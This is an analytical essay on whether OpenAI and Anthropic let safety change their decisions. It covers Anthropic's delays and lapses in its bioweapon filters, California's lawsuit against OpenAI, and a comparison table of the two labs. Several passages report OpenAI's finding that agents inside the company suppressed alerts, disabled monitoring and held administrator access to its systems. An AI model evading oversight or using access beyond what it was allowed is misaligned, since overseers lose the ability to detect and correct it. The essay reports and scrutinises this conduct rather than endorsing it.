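In February, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, so that it would delay a model only while it believed it had a significant lead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Critics could fairly say that the company removed the commitment just before it would have mattered, but if Amodei's account is right, it was withholding its best model in the month it weakened the rule.

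Another lapse is harder to defend. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models, about 133 million in total, for eleven months until April 2026. This was decoupling in its simplest form, although Anthropic disclosed it itself in August and contractors may be less likely than strangers to want a weapon.

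On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the Hugging Face attack resulted from a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

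No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He added that since July OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support his first point, but they are not evidence against the more specific allegation that OpenAI's staff saw warnings in May and June and let the work continue.

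The attorney general will also find it hard to prove a culture from one incident, even a bad one. The warnings show that information failed to reach the right people, which can happen in a company that cares a lot about safety but communicates badly. Evidence that someone asked to stop the tests and a manager refused because of a deadline would be much more damaging. No such evidence is public, but each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other, so the case may reveal more about who approved the tests than OpenAI's reports have.

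The fines alone are unlikely to worry OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so a defendant with 80 violations would owe $200,000, although the state may count violations differently. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, would matter much more.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on the five tests

The tests of real orientation give a mixed result for both companies, and the most informative answers are in private records.

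| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A review changed a decision | Probably: it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Who asked for this is not known | Not known: the delay may have come from a review or from Amodei himself |
| The change was costly | Yes, by its own account. The amount is not known | Yes, by its own account. The amount is not known |
| The company records when someone overrules a reviewer | Not known | Not known |
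| The safeguard survived a reorganisation | Not known: the safety teams moved under research only in July | Not known: the staff moves are too recent |
| Bad news reached the top unprompted | Not before the attack, when warnings failed to reach the leaders handling the response. Not known since | Mixed: it found the break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure, but published the lapse in its filters itself |

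Both companies do best on cost, the most telling of the five. A company that never let safety interfere with its plans would not have shelved a model or put off training its next one. But these were very large decisions in a year of intense publicity. The table has almost nothing on ordinary decisions, such as whether a reviewer can get a two-day delay for a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

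Anthropic seems to have handled bad news slightly better than OpenAI, but the difference may arise because OpenAI's incident was examined more closely. That incident was so large that investigators reconstructed it almost hour by hour and found each missed warning. Nobody has published an equally detailed account of what Anthropic's staff saw between April and July, so it is unclear whether they missed warnings too.

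### Why the companies paused

OpenAI had a self-interested reason to stop in July, because its agents had administrator access to some of its own systems, and any company with an intruder in its network will shut things down. Anthropic's delay also serves its own interests, since it is partly meant to stop thieves from copying its model weights. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain by self-interest, because the model's behaviour was mainly a danger to the people who would have used it and to others outside the company.

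Concern about legal liability probably influenced OpenAI's response. By the time the company learned that it was responsible, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. In late August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Lawyers presumably advised caution from the first day. But most of the early steps came before the subpoena, and a company worried only about lawsuits might have published much less about what its staff had missed.

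Regulation explains more about Anthropic's delay. A company that wants every developer to slow down has a much better case if it has already slowed down itself, and a law that also held back its rivals would reduce the competitive disadvantage of delaying. The delay could still be sincere, because someone who believed the race was dangerous would also want a law, knowing that stopping alone lets others go ahead.

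Some readers suspected that Anthropic's warnings were advertising for its stock market listing. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero mentions this reading of Amodei's first essay on slowing down, from September, but takes Amodei's worries at face value. Anthropic listed on 19 November and announced the delay to the wider public eleven days later. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. If the announcement caused the rise, the delay was hardly a sacrifice. However, funds that track a major share index had to buy Anthropic's stock that same day, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise came from the announcement. Anthropic had also presented the delay to investors as a risk, which counts against the suspicion that it was advertising.

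Reputation matters to both companies, particularly with recruits. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choice in ways outsiders cannot see.

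Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted training within a few weeks of each other in the summer, so neither lost as much ground as it would have by stopping alone. The winter delay is a better test in this respect, because no rival has announced a matching one.

The companies almost certainly changed their plans, so these explanations matter mainly for predicting when they will pause. A pause that depends on lawsuits will become less likely once the cases are over, as will one that depends on publicity once newspapers lose interest. Executives who fear a visible failure may still give their safety staff real power, as seems to have happened with some privacy officers, but only if the fear lasts.

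Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company now has public shareholders, and by January a competitor may be about to release a stronger model. If Anthropic's safety staff ask for another month then and get it, marketing will be a much less convincing explanation for the delay than it was in November.
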